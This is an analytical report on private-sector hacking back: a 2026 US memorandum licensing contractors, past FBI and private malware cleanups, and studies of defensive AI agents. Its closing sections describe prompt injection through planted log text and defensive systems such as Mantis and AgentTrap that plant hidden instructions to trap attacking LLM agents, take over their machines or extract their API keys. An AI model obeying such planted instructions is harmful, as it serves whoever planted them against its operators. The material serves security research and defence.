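A classified annex governs parts of the deconfliction and targeting rules, so the full process may be more detailed.

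The program would be of little use to the hospital on the night of the attack because the public text has no emergency exception, whereas PPD-20 and Japan's law each have one. A company that discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure must notify the center immediately, but it gains no permission to intervene. The program is better suited to a later operation against the gang's other servers.

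Even then, the company might have to wait for deconfliction. Nick Leiserson, speaking on a panel covered in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), said the design could offer speed or deconfliction but not both. Companies with more leeway are more likely to disrupt an investigation just before an indictment, and preventing this takes up the time the leeway was meant to save. Chertoff points out that the first Trump administration abolished PPD-20's elaborate deconfliction process in 2018 to give military commanders more freedom, and that the second is now building a similar one for contractors.

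### What the directors may approve

The memorandum covers two types of operation. In a cyber surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a computer without its owner's authorization, mainly to collect information, possibly for a later attack. This can involve some manipulation or temporary disruption if the company needs it to get in and does not intend to make the system less usable. A cyber effects operation changes, disrupts or destroys data, computers or the equipment they control. Searching the clinic's server for the gang's tools would be surveillance, and deleting those tools would be an effects operation.

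The directors may not approve an operation with "Critical Outcomes", meaning one likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The public text does not name anyone else who may approve such an operation within the program.

This limit leaves the directors wide discretion. PPD-20's test for presidential approval also covered property damage, economic and diplomatic harm, and retaliation, none of which is a Critical Outcome in itself. Two department officials could therefore approve an operation that ruined a foreign business or angered an ally, although the State Department could object during deconfliction. They could also approve wiping the clinic's appointment records, unless doing so was likely to injure a patient.

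The memorandum has no specific rule for third-party systems abroad, such as the clinic's server. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would at least have barred deliberate intrusion into such systems. Under the memorandum, the clinic would have to rely for protection on the officials' review of international obligations, the classified annex, or any limits the directors wrote into the approval.

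### Telling criminals from states

A foreign group is a permitted target if it commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or US interests, and is neither an institutional part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under such a government's direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

The memorandum would still permit action against a gang that sometimes works for Russian intelligence and otherwise steals for itself, because the government does not wholly operate it. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes the memorandum as stricter, forbidding action against groups associated with states. Gangs with partial state ties are common enough to matter. *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the line between criminal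 hackers and the government is hard to draw in Russia. CSIS adds that North Korea's state hackers steal to evade sanctions, that some Chinese hackers commit crimes on the side, and that scam compounds in Southeast Asia seem to have at least the tacit approval of local elites.

According to CSIS, working out these ties could take months, and by then the chance to act may have gone. The presumption avoids this delay by treating a group as independent when evidence of ties is missing. That is reasonable for a gang of fraudsters nobody has linked to a government, but riskier for a well-protected Russian group, because the Russian government may see the operation as an American attack on its own people. *Private Sector Hackers*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, warns that poorly judged operations could lead adversaries to escalate the campaigns they run with criminals.

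Supporters expect companies to know the criminals well. But Jason Kikta, another member of the Institute for Security and Technology's panel, called it "farcical" to suppose that companies could attribute attacks better than the National Security Agency. The agency could correct a company's mistake during deconfliction if it had the evidence. CSIS would rather have officials list the permitted targets and share the intelligence with companies, which would settle most of these questions before anyone proposed an operation.

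The memorandum also does not clearly limit what counts as cyber-enabled crime. Ransomware and online fraud obviously count. CSIS thinks Mexican drug cartels could qualify too, and companies worry that cartels would take revenge on their employees. On the panel, Leonard Bailey could not rule out surveillance of foreign groups that try to influence American politics, though he hoped existing law would forbid it.

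### Leaving the approved scope

If a company discovers that it has gone beyond the approved limits, for example by accidentally hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop, limit its use of information it should not have collected, and notify the center immediately. The center then tells the Justice Department. The company must also notify the center if it later believes that an approved operation may have Critical Outcomes.

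Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, objects in an essay for Aspen Digital that the contractor itself has to notice its mistakes, stop, report them, and judge whether its operation is about to kill somebody. He argues that a signature at the start does not amount to supervision when the effects spread at machine speed through networks that no official controls. This is a serious weakness, but the operating procedures could reduce it, for instance by having an official watch the operation live with the ability to cut off the company's access.

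The departments may also require a company to put at least $1 million into a bond or escrow account, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. Losing $1 million could make a small firm careful but would matter little to a large defense contractor. The memorandum doesn't set aside any of the money for people whose computers a company damages, so the clinic could not count on it for compensation.

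### Who holds the authority

The president has delegated a form of standing authority to the two directors, who can keep approving operations below the Critical Outcomes limit without going back to the president. Companies have no standing authority to hack back. They get permission for one package at a time, so a company needs new approval from the directors to act against a different gang, or even against another server belonging to the same gang.

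A company's freedom in practice will depend on the size of a package, which the memorandum does not define. A package might cover one server for an evening or everything a gang uses for six months. A large package would let the company choose targets and timing, much as Canada's broad early authorizations did. The two directors will be under some pressure to approve large packages because they cannot closely study hundreds of small ones. Under the memorandum, the center is to automate parts of the program where appropriate, but the directors must still review every package.

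### Contractors and their legal risks

The administration treats the companies as contractors who help federal agents. The memorandum describes their operations as part of lawful federal law enforcement so that the companies can share the agencies' exemption from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. No court has yet tested this theory. Bailey stresses that the memorandum creates no new authority and cannot override the act or the surveillance laws.

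Chertoff goes through the other protections and finds gaps in each:

- **Civil lawsuits.** Contractors have had immunity from some state claims when they did what the government told them to. But in a recent case about the contractor Fluor, the Supreme Court ruled that this does not cover conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize. A company that went beyond its package could be liable for the damage.
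- **State prosecution.** Under *In re Neagle*, an old Supreme Court case, states cannot prosecute federal officers for carrying out their federal duties. It is unclear whether a private company's employees get the same protection.
- **Federal prosecution.** No immunity doctrine applies, so companies would need a promise from the government in the contract or a separate letter.

AI agents make these gaps more dangerous for a company. An agent that ignores the approved limits is acting outside government supervision, and Chertoff warns of significant liability. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* adds that an agent could trigger lawsuits or the loss of the bond "at machine speed", before anyone at the company notices.

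According to Bailey, companies stay protected only if they follow the government's directions and use no discretion of their own. They may even lose some of their current powers, because certain laws let service providers protect their own systems only when they are not acting for the government. Companies are therefore safest when they show the least of the initiative that the White House wants from them.

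None of these protections would bind a court in the clinic's country. Bailey told the panel that companies were "buying a lot of risk without much protection". Jen Ellis, another panelist, thought multinationals might pass the work to smaller firms without foreign business, but it is unclear whether the program would allow this.

The contractor theory also creates a risk for the US government, because a state is responsible under international law for hackers it directs. Closer government supervision strengthens a company's legal defense under US law, but it also makes it harder for the government to disown an operation that goes wrong.

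### Are the companies privateers?

Lynch mainly argues that the program revives letters of marque without Congress's approval. He thinks its bonds show this. The Continental Congress required privateers to post bonds of $5,000 in 1776, or $10,000 for larger ships, and Congress required bonds again in 1812. Ordinary contractors post bonds to guarantee that the government gets what it paid for, whereas the program's bonds, like the privateers', are meant to control how a private party uses force.

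The comparison to privateers is limited because, as Lynch acknowledges, privateers had a general license to hunt, while these companies need approval for each operation and take no share of what they seize. The departments could also drop the bond without changing anything else in the program. But the program would resemble privateering much more closely if the departments approved vague packages and then left the companies alone.

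Lynch's argument about who should do the work is stronger. Federal procurement policy reserves some functions for government employees because they are "so intimately related to the public interest", and Lynch wants offensive cyber operations to be among them. CSIS points out that private firms have long sold hacking tools and access to the government. Leiserson replies that those firms handed their products to government operators, and that telling companies to run the operations is new. The administration could answer that federal directors decide whether to hack and the company only carries out their decision. That would be convincing if all the important decisions came before an operation, but an employee who finds patient records on what was supposed to be a criminal's server has to decide what to do next, and the directors may not know about it until later.

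Lynch would rather expand joint takedowns such as those of the criminal groups Emotet, Hive and LockBit. In those operations, governments used warrants and allied police, and companies supplied expertise. Joint takedowns are safer, but they take a lot of investigators' time, and the administration wants more operations than its own staff can run. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) says American consumers reported losing over $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Leiserson could see the case for spending billions on contractors if that were the only way to act within a year, but he had not seen a budget for it.

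### Where the program stands

The memorandum did not itself authorize any operation, as ComplexDiscovery noted in August. It gave the directors 60 days, until about October 11, to establish operating procedures. Cairncross was still defending the idea on September 30, arguing that it would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

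The latest detailed report is from October 15, four days after the deadline. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that the administration was still working to fill the leadership posts and had not decided how to pay or protect companies. The administration cannot put off the payment decision, because federal law generally bars agencies from accepting free work.

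As of December 5, 2026, the procedures, the directors' names, and any list of participants do not appear to be public. Officials may have finished the procedures and kept them secret, since parts must follow the classified annex. They may also have approved an operation without announcing it, although questions still unsettled in October make an early start less likely. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives at companies capable of large-scale operations will accept such poorly defined risks.

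The directors must report on the program to two White House officials by February 8, 2027, and every year after that. The memorandum does not require them to publish the report or send it to Congress. The 48-hour notice rule for sensitive military cyber operations does not cover the program either, because the Justice and Homeland Security departments run it. CSIS wants the White House to agree with congressional leaders on which committees will oversee the program, since the homeland security, judiciary and intelligence committees could all claim that role.

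## What has happened when defenders reached into other people's computers?

Since 2011, US agents with court orders have stopped or deleted malicious software on thousands of computers whose owners mostly did not know it was there. No serious damage has been widely reported, though most of the evidence comes from the agencies that ran the cleanups. Some private efforts went much worse, disrupting government networks, popular blogs and millions of internet names.

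### Coreflood, 2011

In the Coreflood operation, substitute servers sent infected computers a command to stop running the malicious software. An FBI official called the operation the first of its kind. A federal court in Connecticut approved it through a temporary restraining order, and the government also obtained warrants for the original servers and 29 domain names. The government did not have to search for infected computers, because they contacted the substitute servers. Those servers responded only to computers in the United States. The Department of Justice promised to tell owners how to opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running.

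Within ten days, contacts from US computers had fallen by nearly 90%, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Contacts from abroad fell by more than 75%, even though the government's servers sent no command to stop there. Much of the decline therefore probably came from seizing the old servers, which kept Coreflood from updating itself and let antivirus programs catch up with it. The government never learned how many computers it had affected, because its servers collected no information that would distinguish one from another.

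The owners the FBI could identify included three airports, a police department and about 20 hospitals or health care companies, so a faulty command would have reached hospitals too. One hospital network found Coreflood on roughly 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the program had stopped running, the staff could concentrate on repairs instead of rushing to stop the loss of data.

The FBI was more cautious about removing Coreflood and asked owners for written consent. It had tested the uninstall command on computers it infected for the purpose, according to a court filing, *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011). According to Krebs on Security (2011), by June the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 victims, none of whom reported a problem. The FBI then proposed to retire its server, although Coreflood would start running again on any computer nobody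 had cleaned. It relied on its control of the domain names to keep the criminals out.

### Cleanups by warrant

A 2016 change to the federal rules made such operations easier by letting one magistrate judge authorize remote searches across the country if hackers have damaged computers in at least five judicial districts. The FBI must show probable cause, describe the computers and what it will seize, act within 14 days, and make reasonable efforts to give each owner a copy of the warrant. The judge can delay that notice, normally for up to 30 days, so that publicity does not warn the hackers. The owner does not have to be a suspect. In one application, the FBI cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision that allows searches of innocent people's property for evidence of a crime.

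The FBI used this rule in April 2021 against web shells, small scripts that hackers had planted on Microsoft Exchange email servers to control them remotely. Microsoft had disclosed the attacks on March 2, but many owners could not find or remove the scripts. The Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents and [Proposed] Order* (2021) includes the FBI's plan. The warrant listed the exact location of every web shell. Agents would enter each script's password, copy the script as evidence and send a command to delete only that file. The FBI had tested the command on its own server and briefed an outside expert on the code.

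The operation removed web shells from hundreds of computers, but the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* warned that it did not fix the flaw the hackers had used or remove anything else they had installed. The FBI emailed owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to pass the message to the others. An owner who missed the message could easily assume the server had always been safe.

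In December 2023 the FBI obtained a warrant against the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked home and office routers that the Chinese state-backed group Volt Typhoon used to hide its attacks. The FBI had found hundreds of infected routers but could not list them all, so the warrant described a way to recognize them. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, agents would send a command in the botnet's format, which only an infected router would answer. They would then delete the malicious software and change settings to make reinfection harder.

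The FBI had tested the deletion on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the network. Owners could reverse the changes, but they might not hear about them for 60 days. Many would have had little reason to check for changes, because the manufacturers no longer supported these old models.

The cleanup of PlugX, a spying tool used by a Chinese hacking group, came closer to standing authority. French police had gained access to its command server. Whenever an infected computer contacted the server, the server requested the computer's address and, if it was in the United States, sent a self-delete command that the hackers had built into PlugX. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the last warrant describes tests showing that the command did not affect legitimate files. Nobody had to approve sending the command to each computer, and it could go out at any hour.

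Each PlugX warrant lasted only 14 days, however, so the FBI had to keep going back to court. It obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and cleaned about 4,258 US computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice. The French security company Sekoia supported a parallel effort in ten other countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that that effort sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 internet addresses, more than ten per address. Counts of commands can therefore greatly overstate how many computers a cleanup reached.

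### The cases of 2026

Governments carried out several more cleanups in 2026. In April the FBI announced Operation Masquerade, which targeted TP-Link routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. The hackers had changed the routers' DNS settings, which determine where a device looks up internet names, so they could send some users to fake websites and steal their passwords. The FBI restored the settings and blocked the method the hackers had used to get in.

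iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the FBI changed thousands of routers without their owners' prior knowledge. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped test the FBI's commands, and owners could undo the changes with a factory reset.

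SecurityWeek reported that police from four countries removed malicious code from 14,971 websites in June in an operation against the SocGholish network, which spreads malware through hacked sites. In late August, CrowdStrike led the technical operation against Sality, a network whose infected computers pass commands directly to each other, while government agencies seized domains. The Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* presents the Sality operation as a model of cooperation with companies.

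The most recent case is Gootloader, malware that criminals used in ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims. In November, agents with court authorization removed it from more than 100 servers, according to the Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The announcement does not explain how they tested the removal. In September, DiMolfetta reported in *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (2026) that the FBI's new strategy calls for more frequent disruptions. A faster pace could leave less time to prepare each one.

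A safe cleanup may not have a lasting effect. In 2018 the Justice Department disrupted VPNFilter, a network of hijacked devices run by the Russian military hacking group Sandworm. The department later acknowledged that an apparent replacement had emerged by June 2019.

### Welchia, 2003

In August 2003, an unknown author released Welchia, a worm (self-spreading program) apparently meant to repair computers. Another worm, Blaster, had been infecting Windows machines through a known flaw. Welchia searched for machines with the same flaw, broke in, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. The author had no permission to do this but programmed Welchia to delete itself on January 1, 2004.

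*The Welchia Worm* (Bransfield, 2003) reports that Welchia sent so many test signals while searching for new machines that it overwhelmed networks, and that it left a backdoor on the machines it entered. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* adds that many computers on the same network tried to download the fix at once. The worm brought web access to a near standstill on 50,000 US Navy computers. It also disrupted the Department of Veterans Affairs and, a few weeks later, disabled the State Department's system for screening visa applicants for several hours.

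The Navy had not needed Welchia. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), the Navy's antivirus software had already kept Blaster out, and the Navy was still testing Microsoft's fix because earlier fixes had caused trouble. Welchia overrode the decision to test the fix first, without accounting for the reason behind it. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote on a security mailing list that the Navy's trouble should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

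### Blue Security, 2006

Blue Security, an Israeli company, tried to make spam too troublesome to send. Its users installed a program called Blue Frog, which reported spam and sent complaints to the websites advertised in it. No court or agency approved the campaign. Complaints from hundreds of thousands of users could overwhelm a website, and critics called this an attack, although Blue Frog did not break into computers. eWeek reported the chief executive's claim that six of the world's ten biggest spammers had stopped emailing the company's users, but no one independently verified it.

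Blue Security let spammers remove its users from their mailing lists without revealing the users' addresses. But Techdirt's *Blue Security's Bad Publicity Week Continues* (2006) explains that a spammer could identify the users by comparing a list before and after the removal. In early May 2006, both users and people who had nothing to do with the company began receiving threatening messages.

Attackers then flooded Blue Security's website with traffic. The company redirected visitors to its blog, hosted by Six Apart, and the attack traffic followed. Six Apart's services, including TypePad and LiveJournal, went down, and millions of blogs went offline. The Register (2006) reported that network operators quickly traced the problem to the redirection.

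Blue Security gave up two weeks later. Krebs (2006) reports in *Blue Security Kicked While It's Down* that within hours, another attack knocked its farewell message and thousands of other websites offline. The company had provoked an attacker it could not defend itself against, and much of the harm fell on other people.

### No-IP, 2014

No-IP gives customers a fixed internet name for a device whose numerical address keeps changing, such as a home security camera. Criminals used some of these names to control infected computers. Microsoft told a federal court in Nevada that it had found more than 18,000 malicious names, and the court let it take over 23 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft was supposed to intercept the malicious traffic and let the rest through.

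When Microsoft took control on June 30, 2014, millions of legitimate names stopped working. No-IP noticed at once because customers flooded it with requests for help. A No-IP spokesperson told Krebs on Security (2014) that only about 2,000 of the names on Microsoft's list were still active, while four million names were offline. On those figures, the seizure disabled about 2,000 names for every active malicious one. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* later put the number at nearly five million and said 1.8 million customer websites and devices had become unreachable. These figures come from the injured company, but Microsoft acknowledged in a joint settlement statement that a "technical error" had caused outages.

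No-IP's managers first heard of Microsoft's concerns when somebody knocked on the chief executive's door that morning. If Microsoft had called earlier, No-IP could have disabled the malicious names itself. Microsoft argued that No-IP had not done enough about the abuse, despite numerous reports from security companies over the previous year. Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, according to the EFF, a digital rights group.

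### MonsterMind

In August 2014, *Wired* published an interview in which Edward Snowden described MonsterMind, a program he said the National Security Agency was developing. It would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack and block the attack automatically. Snowden said it could also strike back without human involvement.

Other leaked documents support parts of this account. *Der Spiegel* published slides in 2015 about Tutelage, an NSA system that detected attacks on military networks and could block or redirect them. *The Intercept* had earlier described Turbine, which automated the control of spying software on large numbers of hacked computers. But no published document describes MonsterMind or shows that the agency combined its automated defenses and hacking tools into a system that retaliates by itself. The NSA declined to discuss MonsterMind with *Wired*, and it is not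 publicly known whether anyone finished or used it.

Snowden objected that attackers can disguise where an attack comes from. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the program might then strike a Russian hospital. He also thought the program would have to inspect nearly all private communications entering the United States.

The first objection holds whether or not MonsterMind existed, but it needs refining. The sender of a flood of junk traffic can write a false return address on each packet. A false address rarely works when the attacker needs a reply, as when controlling a program on a hospital's network, because the reply goes to that address. But the attacker can also hide behind a hijacked computer, so in the hospital case a system that checked only for forged addresses would still strike the clinic.

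### What separates the clean cases from the harmful ones?

| Case | Who approved it | Known testing | Reported effect on bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood | A federal court | Uninstall command | None |
| Exchange, KV Botnet and PlugX | Federal magistrate judges | Delete commands | None |
| Welchia | Nobody | None | Slow or unusable networks |
| Blue Security | The company and its users | None for retaliation | Millions of blogs offline |
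| No-IP | A federal court | Unclear | Millions of names offline |

The cleanups' greatest advantage was probably that targeting the wrong computer had almost no effect. A healthy router ignores a command meant for the KV Botnet's software, and a computer without PlugX never contacts the PlugX server. A counterattack aimed at an internet address, however, affects whatever is at that address. This advantage depends on knowing the malicious software well. Before the FBI wrote the command to disable Snake, a Russian spying tool, it studied infected computers with their owners' consent.

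Testing also helped, but a test on one computer would not have caught Welchia's main fault, because Microsoft's fix worked and the damage came from thousands of machines searching and downloading at once. The PlugX command went out to each computer only when it made contact, which spread the work over months and gave the FBI a chance to stop if something went wrong.

Outside approval mattered less than it might appear from the table, since Microsoft also had a court order. The Nevada judge heard only from Microsoft, and the magistrates heard only from the FBI. To apply for a warrant, agents must write down exactly what they will do, but a judge has little way to check their technical claims. Coreflood's domains served only criminals, while No-IP's served millions of other people, and that difference probably affected the results more than the quality of the judges' review.

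Being able to reverse an action limits how long a mistake lasts but doesn't prevent it. Microsoft could give back No-IP's domains, but two days offline would be serious for a clinic. Defenders also need to be able to withstand retaliation. The FBI withstood it from Flax Typhoon, but Blue Security could not survive the retaliation it faced.

None of the cleanups responded to an attack that had begun minutes earlier. The FBI's Exchange warrant took effect more than five weeks after Microsoft disclosed the attacks. The hospital's team would have to act against an unfamiliar program on a foreign server, which these warrants did not cover. It would also have no time to build a copy of the server for testing.

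### How selective is the record?

The FBI chooses which malicious software to remove and presumably drops plans that fail in testing. It also writes the affidavits, and the Justice Department announces the results. An affidavit describes what agents intend to do, so it cannot show that the operation went well. In the Coreflood case, the lack of complaints about the uninstall command came from 24 victims who had agreed to it. If an operation broke an old router, the owner would probably blame the router's age.

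A lack of complaints is weaker evidence that a cleanup was safe if few owners would have complained about damage. As a rough guide, if none of *n* independent cases goes wrong, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Suppose none of the 4,258 PlugX cleanups had produced a complaint. If every owner with a problem would have complained, the command probably damaged no more than about three computers. If only one in a hundred would have noticed the damage, connected it to the FBI and complained, the limit rises to about 300.

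A cleanup that disabled thousands of routers would almost certainly have become known, since administrators noticed Welchia within days and No-IP's customers noticed the outage within hours. The record is therefore good evidence that the cleanups caused no widespread failures, but weak evidence that they harmed nobody.

Much less is known about private companies that hack back. A company that succeeded would be admitting to a crime by announcing it, and one that damaged a stranger's server would have even more reason to keep quiet.

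## What can defensive AI agents do today, and what are they allowed to do?

Defensive AI agents can already investigate an alarm, block a hostile connection and steer an intruder into a decoy, all on the defender's own network. In laboratory tests, some have also tricked an attacker's AI agent into handing over a password or letting the defender into the attacker's machine, although newer attack agents often refuse. Most of these tests are small, and they rarely measure how often a defensive agent would interrupt harmless work. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber agents. A private company has no more right to hack back with an AI agent than with its own staff.

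### How a defensive agent works

Between 2016 and 2020, a NATO research group developed a general design for software that could defend a military vehicle or another machine without human help. Kott (2023) explains in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* that the group did not want to rely on people because there are too few experts to watch every machine, and an attacker may cut or fake the link to a remote security center. The defender may also have only seconds to respond, for example if somebody takes control of a moving car.

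The design has five functions, which would work roughly as follows in the hospital case. The agent first senses what is happening by collecting records from the computers and recognizing that a program is wiping files. It then plans by drawing up several responses, predicting their effects and choosing one that fits its goals and limits. If it has no time to plan, it uses simple rules that link a condition to an action. It may consult other agents or a control center, for example to have another machine close a connection. Next it acts, checking whether each step worked and changing the plan if it did not. Finally, it learns from the result.

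Kott's agent may stop programs and destroy software or data, but only within its rules of engagement and on friendly computers. In exceptional cases it may copy itself to another machine if that machine is on a network that has agreed to this, a limit the Welchia worm did not have. The agent could still damage the computers it protects, so it has to weigh that risk against the harm of doing nothing. In rare cases it should contact a person, switch to a safe mode or delete itself.

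Today's agents use a language model for much of this work. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, uses a tool such as a log search, reads the result and plans again, with a record of the investigation kept in memory. Older monitoring programs mostly compare traffic with fixed thresholds, whereas an agent that notices a strange login can then examine the user's other logins and the machines the user reached.

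Lazer and colleagues rank AI systems by autonomy, from level 0 (a single fixed response) to level 4 (continuous planning, acting and learning). They rate the security risk as high at level 3, where a system plans and acts with little oversight, and very high at level 4, because such a system is hard to audit. Attackers can also plant false information in the memory that an agent needs for long investigations, which can mislead it later.

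### Blocking and reconfiguring the defender's network

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) built agents that use predelegated authority on a small scale, at the lowest level of active defense. When a sensor raises an alarm, a language model searches the network's records, up to a set number of times. The model has no access to the firewall. It fills in a report with fixed fields, and an ordinary program checks that the report is complete and that the requested action is on an approved list. The program blocks the connection only if the report passes both checks.

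The agents contained 13 of 18 simulated attacks modeled on those of DarkSide, the ransomware group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. In four of the other trials, the program rejected the model's report because it was malformed, and in one the agent decided not to act. Rejecting a report doesn't harm bystanders, but it lets the attack continue. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

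The study did not measure false positives, which could matter more to a hospital than a few missed attacks. Hostile traffic often looks ordinary. A program that regularly contacts an outside server may be receiving commands from an attacker or downloading antivirus updates, and a large transfer may be a theft or a nightly backup. Barbieri and colleagues give each agent a file describing the network's normal services to help it distinguish hostile activity from routine activity.

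Even a very accurate agent would make many mistakes, because attacks are rare. Suppose the hospital's computers make 100,000 outside connections a day and ten of them are hostile. An agent that catches all ten and misjudges only 0.1% of the rest would also block about 100 harmless connections, so fewer than one in ten of its blocks would be correct. Staff could quickly undo a wrong block if they noticed it, but a wrong deletion on somebody else's server might be permanent.

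An attacker can also cause mistakes deliberately by influencing the records the model reads. A misleading program name or a sentence planted in a log could persuade the model that a harmless server is hostile. Planted text that the model mistakes for instructions or evidence is called prompt injection. The approved list of actions limits the damage to unnecessary blocks. Barbieri and colleagues also want the program to reject any target that does not appear in the records the agent searched, although they checked this only after the trials. An attacker could get around that check by sending traffic through a clinic so that the clinic appears in the records. If the approved list included deleting files on outside machines, the attacker could then trick the agent into deleting the clinic's files.

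Other agents try to change the network so that the same attack fails next time. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among several agents that propose changes to firewalls, routers and computers, write the commands and criticize the results. The researchers tried each change on an emulated network running real manufacturers' software, then repeated the attack and checked whether the computers could still reach each other and the internet.

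Of 1,782 attempted changes, 46.7% hindered the attack and passed the connection checks, compared with 10.7% when a single agent did everything. About three-quarters of the improvement came from dividing the roles and the rest from the repeated criticism. However, a change counted as hindering the attack if it reduced the attacker's progress at all. Combining approved changes stopped about 52% of the attack's steps, with no further gain beyond four changes.

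So more than half of the changes either did not help or broke something. That does no harm in an emulator, and Frydman and colleagues leave it to people to install the approved changes on a real network. Their checks consisted of a test message inside the network and a web request. Both could succeed while a hospital's scanners had lost contact with its patient records, so a hospital would need stricter checks. The agents ran on a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and stronger models may do better. But the simulated attackers followed a script, and a real attacker would look for a way around each change.

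### Decoys for attacking agents

Attackers use AI agents too, and those agents learn about a target mainly from the target's own replies, which gives defenders many chances to deceive them. The system in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to read a web application's source code before the application goes online and plan a decoy that fits it. Once the system confirms that a visitor is an attacker, it sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so an exploit that would have worked on the real application works only on the copy. In one set of experiments, attackers compromised none of the real targets.

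This is useful against fast attackers because it protects systems with flaws that the defender has not had time to fix, and it acts only on the defender's own systems. A false positive would do a different kind of harm from a wrong block. A nurse mistaken for an attacker might keep entering notes into the copy without realizing that no colleague could see them.

Attack agents are getting better at spotting decoys. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *AgentSnare* that advanced agents gradually recognize fixed decoys and return to the real target, so the researchers trained a small model to invent new decoys during the attack. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind attacks, cites an attack agent that identified common honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time without the list. An attacker can therefore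 defeat many standard decoys just by writing better instructions. However, some agents keep acting on traps even after saying they recognize them.

*Optional Traps* (2026) tests a simpler approach, with ordinary decoy assets and a fake credential that raises an alarm if anyone uses it. Legitimate users have no reason to try the credential, so false alarms should be rare. The credential also contains no hidden instructions, so it does not depend on how a particular model reacts to them. Few studies compare a network with decoys to an equally well-secured one without them, so there is still little evidence about how much decoys add to other precautions.

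### Turning an attacker's agent against its owner

Defenders can also plant instructions for the attacking agent to follow. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that runs fake services with obvious weaknesses. When an agent breaks into one, Mantis adds text to the reply that the agent reads but a person would not see on screen. The text congratulates the agent on its progress and tells it what to do next. Mantis adds this text only after a break-in because ordinary visitors have no reason to exploit the weakness, and because the researchers found agents easier to manipulate once they had made progress.

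Mantis has two modes. In tarpit mode, it sends the attacker's agent to search an endless tree of fake folders with tempting names. Each level can contain thousands of folders, so the agent reads more text and the attacker pays more to use the model. In counterstrike mode, Mantis gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the machine the agent is running on.

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three attack agents that used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without Mantis, the agents broke into easy practice machines in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the setup. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and the tarpit or counterstrike worked in about 95%. Agents caught in the tarpit never tried to turn back. The counterstrike was slightly more reliable than the tarpit because it had to fool the agent only once.

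Those models are more than two years old, and developers increasingly train newer ones to resist planted instructions. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested eight attack agents built on more recent models. Its decoy appears to require an API key, a kind of password that lets a program use an online service. Some agents then look for their own key and send it to the decoy. The defense reduced successful attacks on the real target only from 95.8% of runs to 79.2%, and it captured a key in nine of 48 runs (18.8%).

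All nine keys came from two agents running on DeepSeek models. These agents leaked their key in all six runs with the lighter Flash model and in three of six with the stronger Pro model. None of the 18 runs with Claude models produced a key, mainly because the models detected the trick and refused. Another agent, Strix, ran its attack tools in a sandbox that could not reach the key, so it could not have leaked the key even if the decoy had fooled its model.

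Planted instructions therefore seem to work best against attackers who use weaker models and poorly designed agents. There may be many such attackers, and the instructions take little effort to add. But the more capable attackers, whom a hospital has more reason to fear, are the least likely to be fooled. The AgentTrap experiment also tested only one kind of software flaw, with three runs for each combination of agent and model.

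These methods differ in whether the defender acts beyond its own network.

| Method | Effect on the attacker's side | Does the defender reach outside its network? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy, fake credential or isolated copy | The agent wastes time | No |
| Tarpit with planted instructions | The agent keeps working and its costs rise | Only through the text it sends. If the attacker is using a stolen account, the account's owner may pay. |
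| Tricking the agent into sending its key | The agent takes the key from its own machine | In effect, yes, because data leaves the attacker's machine. Using the key would mean entering an outside account. |
| Mantis counterstrike | The agent opens its own machine to the defender | Yes |

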